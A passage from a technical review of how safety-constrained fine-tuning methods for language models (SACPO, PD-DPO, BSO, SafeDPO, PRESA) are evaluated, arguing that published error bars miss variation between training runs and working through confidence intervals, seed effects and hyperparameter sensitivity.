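Testing on more prompts reduces the values in the second and third rows but not the first, because every response comes from the same trained policy. If the developer measured a rate of 3% on 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 2.3% to 3.7%. That interval is sound for this policy, but most new training runs would produce a policy whose true rate is outside it. The developer needs at least two training runs to estimate $\sigma_T$.

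Similarly, separating the effect of the prompts from the effect of sampling requires at least two responses per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues sampled only one, so a harmful response in their test could come from a prompt that nearly always produces one or from a prompt that rarely does. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each harmful request and found that, for some models, most of these requests seem to produce a harmful response only rarely.

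### A safe model and a reliable method

A developer needs only a good test of a particular model to show that it meets the constraint. Showing that a training method reliably produces such models requires several training runs.

Suppose five runs of a method produce models with violation rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 9%. The average is 3%, so the method meets a 4% limit on average, but the fifth model's rate is more than twice the limit. Testing every model before release would catch this. But a developer who tests only the first model, then retrains every month on updated data, would eventually release a model like the fifth.

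Five runs are also too few to establish much about the method. Their rates have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the t-based 95% upper confidence bound on the average is 6.2%, well above 4%. Four of the five models pass, but the share of all runs that would pass could be as low as 34%. Showing that at least 90% of runs meet the limit would take 29 runs without a failure, so the experiment with 30 HC-RLHF policies is close to the smallest that could support such a claim.

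The spread between measured rates also includes errors in the tests. If each of the five models had given 200 responses, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Subtracting that variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 3.2 points due to training, so in this example most of the spread would come from real differences between the models.

Published comparisons often mix claims about a particular model with claims about a training method. Du and colleagues tested the SACPO and P-SACPO models released by their developers, so those results describe particular models. They trained new SafeDPO and PECAN models using the published code. For SafeDPO, they left out the original procedure's additional supervised fine-tuning so that all the methods would start from the same model. A poor SafeDPO result could therefore come from the method, the missing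 step or an unlucky seed.

### What the published error bars cover

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) reports repeated runs, though for policies that control simulated robots and cars rather than for language models. Its method, PRESA, learns offline from preferences between short stretches of behaviour and from labels that mark each stretch as safe or unsafe. The researchers evaluated every task with three random seeds and three cost limits.

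| Method | Repeated training | What the published spread or interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| SACPO | None reported | Three gradings of the same responses by GPT-4 |
| MoCAN | One model per λ | Resampled test results |
| C-DPO | One model per λ | Differences in cost between responses |
| SafeDPO, as retrained for the BSO and PD-DPO papers | None reported | No spread given |
| PD-DPO | None reported | No spread given |
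| BSO | None reported | No spread given |
| PRESA | Three random seeds | No spread given, only averages |

None of these error bars measures variation between training runs. The caption of the SACPO paper's results table refers to three random seeds, which are easy to mistake for separate training runs.

The SACPO results suggest that repeated grading understates the uncertainty. In one series, Wachi and colleagues trained for helpfulness with KTO and then for safety with DPO. We would expect helpfulness to fall steadily as λ rises, but the win rates at λ = 1, 2, 4 and 10 were 73.4%, 68.1%, 72.5% and 59.5%. The win rate rose 4.4 points between λ = 2 and λ = 4, while the published standard deviations for those two models are about 1 point or less. Inconsistent grading is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but differences between the training runs could, as could the particular responses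 each model happened to give.

PRESA's averages can hide failures, as the average of the five invented runs does. Gong and colleagues scale costs so that the limit is 1. PRESA's average cost over ten tasks from SafetyGym, a set of robot simulations, was below 1, but its cost on three of those tasks was above 1. Within a single task, the average over seeds and cost limits could also be acceptable even though one run was unsafe.

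Several of these methods train quickly enough to make repeated runs practical. Nguyen and colleagues report that a run on a single graphics processor takes about 20 minutes for their 0.5-billion-parameter model and 45 minutes for their 3-billion-parameter model. Both SACPO stages together take about two hours on a machine with eight processors.

A single run of each method can't reliably show small differences between them. If the seed changes the violation rate with a standard deviation of 2 points, two equally good methods would differ by 3 points or more in about 29% of single-run comparisons. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about eight runs of each method. For BSO and SafeDPO on the smaller model, those runs would take less than six hours of training.

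### How much do small changes in training matter?

The studies in the table don't report how much results vary between seeds, but some changed one setting at a time. If a small change in a setting has a large and irregular effect, the cause may be variation between runs.

The adaptive version of PD-DPO adjusts λ during training. Du and colleagues ran it with four cost thresholds and scored each model once with a separate cost model.

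| Cost threshold in training | Average cost on test prompts | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

As expected, a looser threshold gives a higher cost and a higher reward. But if the policy were exactly at its limit, raising the threshold by 0.005 should raise the average cost by 0.005. Instead, the cost rose by 1.49 and the reward by 5.7. The training and test cost models have different scales, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the cost rose by about 300 times the change in threshold between 1.495 and 1.5 and by only about 11 times between 1.5 and 1.6.

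These figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main result. Du and colleagues use a threshold of 1.495 for the adaptive version and find that it clearly improves on the fixed version with λ = 2. But in another appendix experiment, using the same test set and scoring models, the fixed version with λ = 3 had an average cost of −10.60 and an average reward of 0.14, both better than the adaptive model in the table. The appendix runs may have used a different set-up, or results may vary widely between runs. Training the 1.495 model several times would show which explanation is right.

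PRESA's results are mixed. One of its settings, α, controls how closely the preference-learning part of training keeps to a reference policy. On a task called BallRun, the cost was 0.09, 0.10, 2.80 and 0.12 at α values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If 2.80 is an average over three seeds, all three runs may have been unsafe, or two may have had costs near 0.1 and the third a cost of about 8.

Gong and colleagues describe PRESA as robust to α and to β, a similar setting for the safety part. But two of the seven distinct combinations they tried on BallRun exceeded the limit, as did four of seven on a second task, DroneCircle. When they raised the required safety level in five steps, though, the cost fell at every step on both tasks. Large random differences between runs would probably have disturbed that pattern, so the jump at α = 0.6 may reflect a setting that works badly or an occasional failure.

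Nguyen and colleagues found that BSO got much worse at each of the two highest settings for how strongly it emphasises pairs that differ in safety, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the decline. Smaller differences are less certain, partly because Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty $C$ and chose the best. If all eight were equally good and results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still appear about 2.8 points better than the average.

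New test prompts would not fully correct this. The chosen model might really be safer than the other seven, and would then do well on new prompts too. But its advantage would come from a lucky training run, and a second model trained with the same $C$ would on average not have it.

### Reversing the order of SACPO's two stages

In theory, the order of SACPO's two stages doesn't matter, but reversing it produced noticeably different models at some settings. Wachi and colleagues suggest this may be because the network can't represent the ideal policy or because DPO doesn't find it.

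Part of the gap has a simpler cause. Write $\beta_h$ for the strength of the KL penalty in the helpfulness stage and $\beta_s$ for its strength in the safety stage. The ideal final policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta_h}\;e^{-c(x,y)/\beta_s}.$$

Swapping the stages leaves this policy unchanged only if $\beta_h$ and $\beta_s$ stay the same. In the experiments, the first stage used $\beta_h = 0.1$ when training for helpfulness and $\beta_s = 0.01$ when training for safety, and the second stage used a range of values. Two models with the same label in the published plots can therefore have different targets.

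| First stage | $\beta_h$ | $\beta_s$ | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety | 0.1 | 0.01 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 0.01 | 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Only the first two rows should match in theory, and they nearly do. Their helpfulness win rates differ by 4.5 points, or about six of the 129 prompts, and their harmlessness win rates differ by about one prompt out of 83. A win rate of 65% on 129 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points, so this pair of models is weak evidence that the order matters. The published table appears to mislabel the second model, repeating the label of the row above it.

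Wachi and colleagues single out the model in the last row as an example of the gap. Its KL penalty in the helpfulness stage was one-tenth as strong as in the other two rows, and it became less helpful than the model it started from, plausibly because of over-optimisation. GPT-4's grades for this model also varied much more than its grades for the others, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for harmlessness, perhaps because the quality of the model's text had declined.

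Testing the effect of order properly would require several runs in each order with the same $\beta_h$ and $\beta_s$. If the average difference between the orders were no larger than the usual difference between two runs in the same order, the theory would hold well enough in practice.

### Are offline methods more stable?

Huang and colleagues argue that alternating between updating the policy and updating λ is often unstable and sensitive to the settings used, and that training once with a fixed λ is more stable. Wachi and colleagues avoid adjusting λ during training for similar reasons.

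While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. The policy takes time to respond, so λ can go too high and make the policy overcautious. The cost then drops below the limit, λ falls, and the cycle can start again. The final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops. In the PD-DPO run that Du and colleagues plot, λ rose and then fell within 20 training steps, and then training ended. Fixing λ in advance removes this problem.

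Even with a steady λ, separate runs may not produce equally safe policies. A DPO-style loss leaves the probabilities of unseen responses largely undetermined, so two seeds could reach the same loss with different violation rates. An online loop can correct some of that difference by raising λ when a run becomes more harmful, but an offline run with a fixed λ can't.

Du and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison. They trained four models with λ fixed at 3 while cutting the first-stage helpfulness data from 100% to 1%, and the average cost changed only from −10.60 to −12.12. The adaptive version's average cost varied by about 8 points across its four thresholds. This fits the claim that a fixed λ is more stable, but one experiment changed the amount of data while the other changed the threshold, and neither repeated a run.

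PRESA's results don't settle the question either. PRESA exceeded the cost limit on 3 of 17 listed tasks, compared with 12 for a version of Safe RLHF. But Gong and colleagues had adapted Safe RLHF to learn offline too, so the comparison shows an advantage of learning directly from feedback over first training reward and cost models. The 30 HC-RLHF policies were trained online and all met their limit, which shows that an online method can be consistent when it trains for a stricter limit than the one it has to meet.

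A direct test would train policies from the same starting model with an offline and an online method, using ten seeds for each, and measure all 20 policies on the same prompts. Even this would reliably detect only a large difference in how much results vary between seeds, because with ten runs per method, one standard deviation would have to be about twice the other for the difference to be statistically significant.
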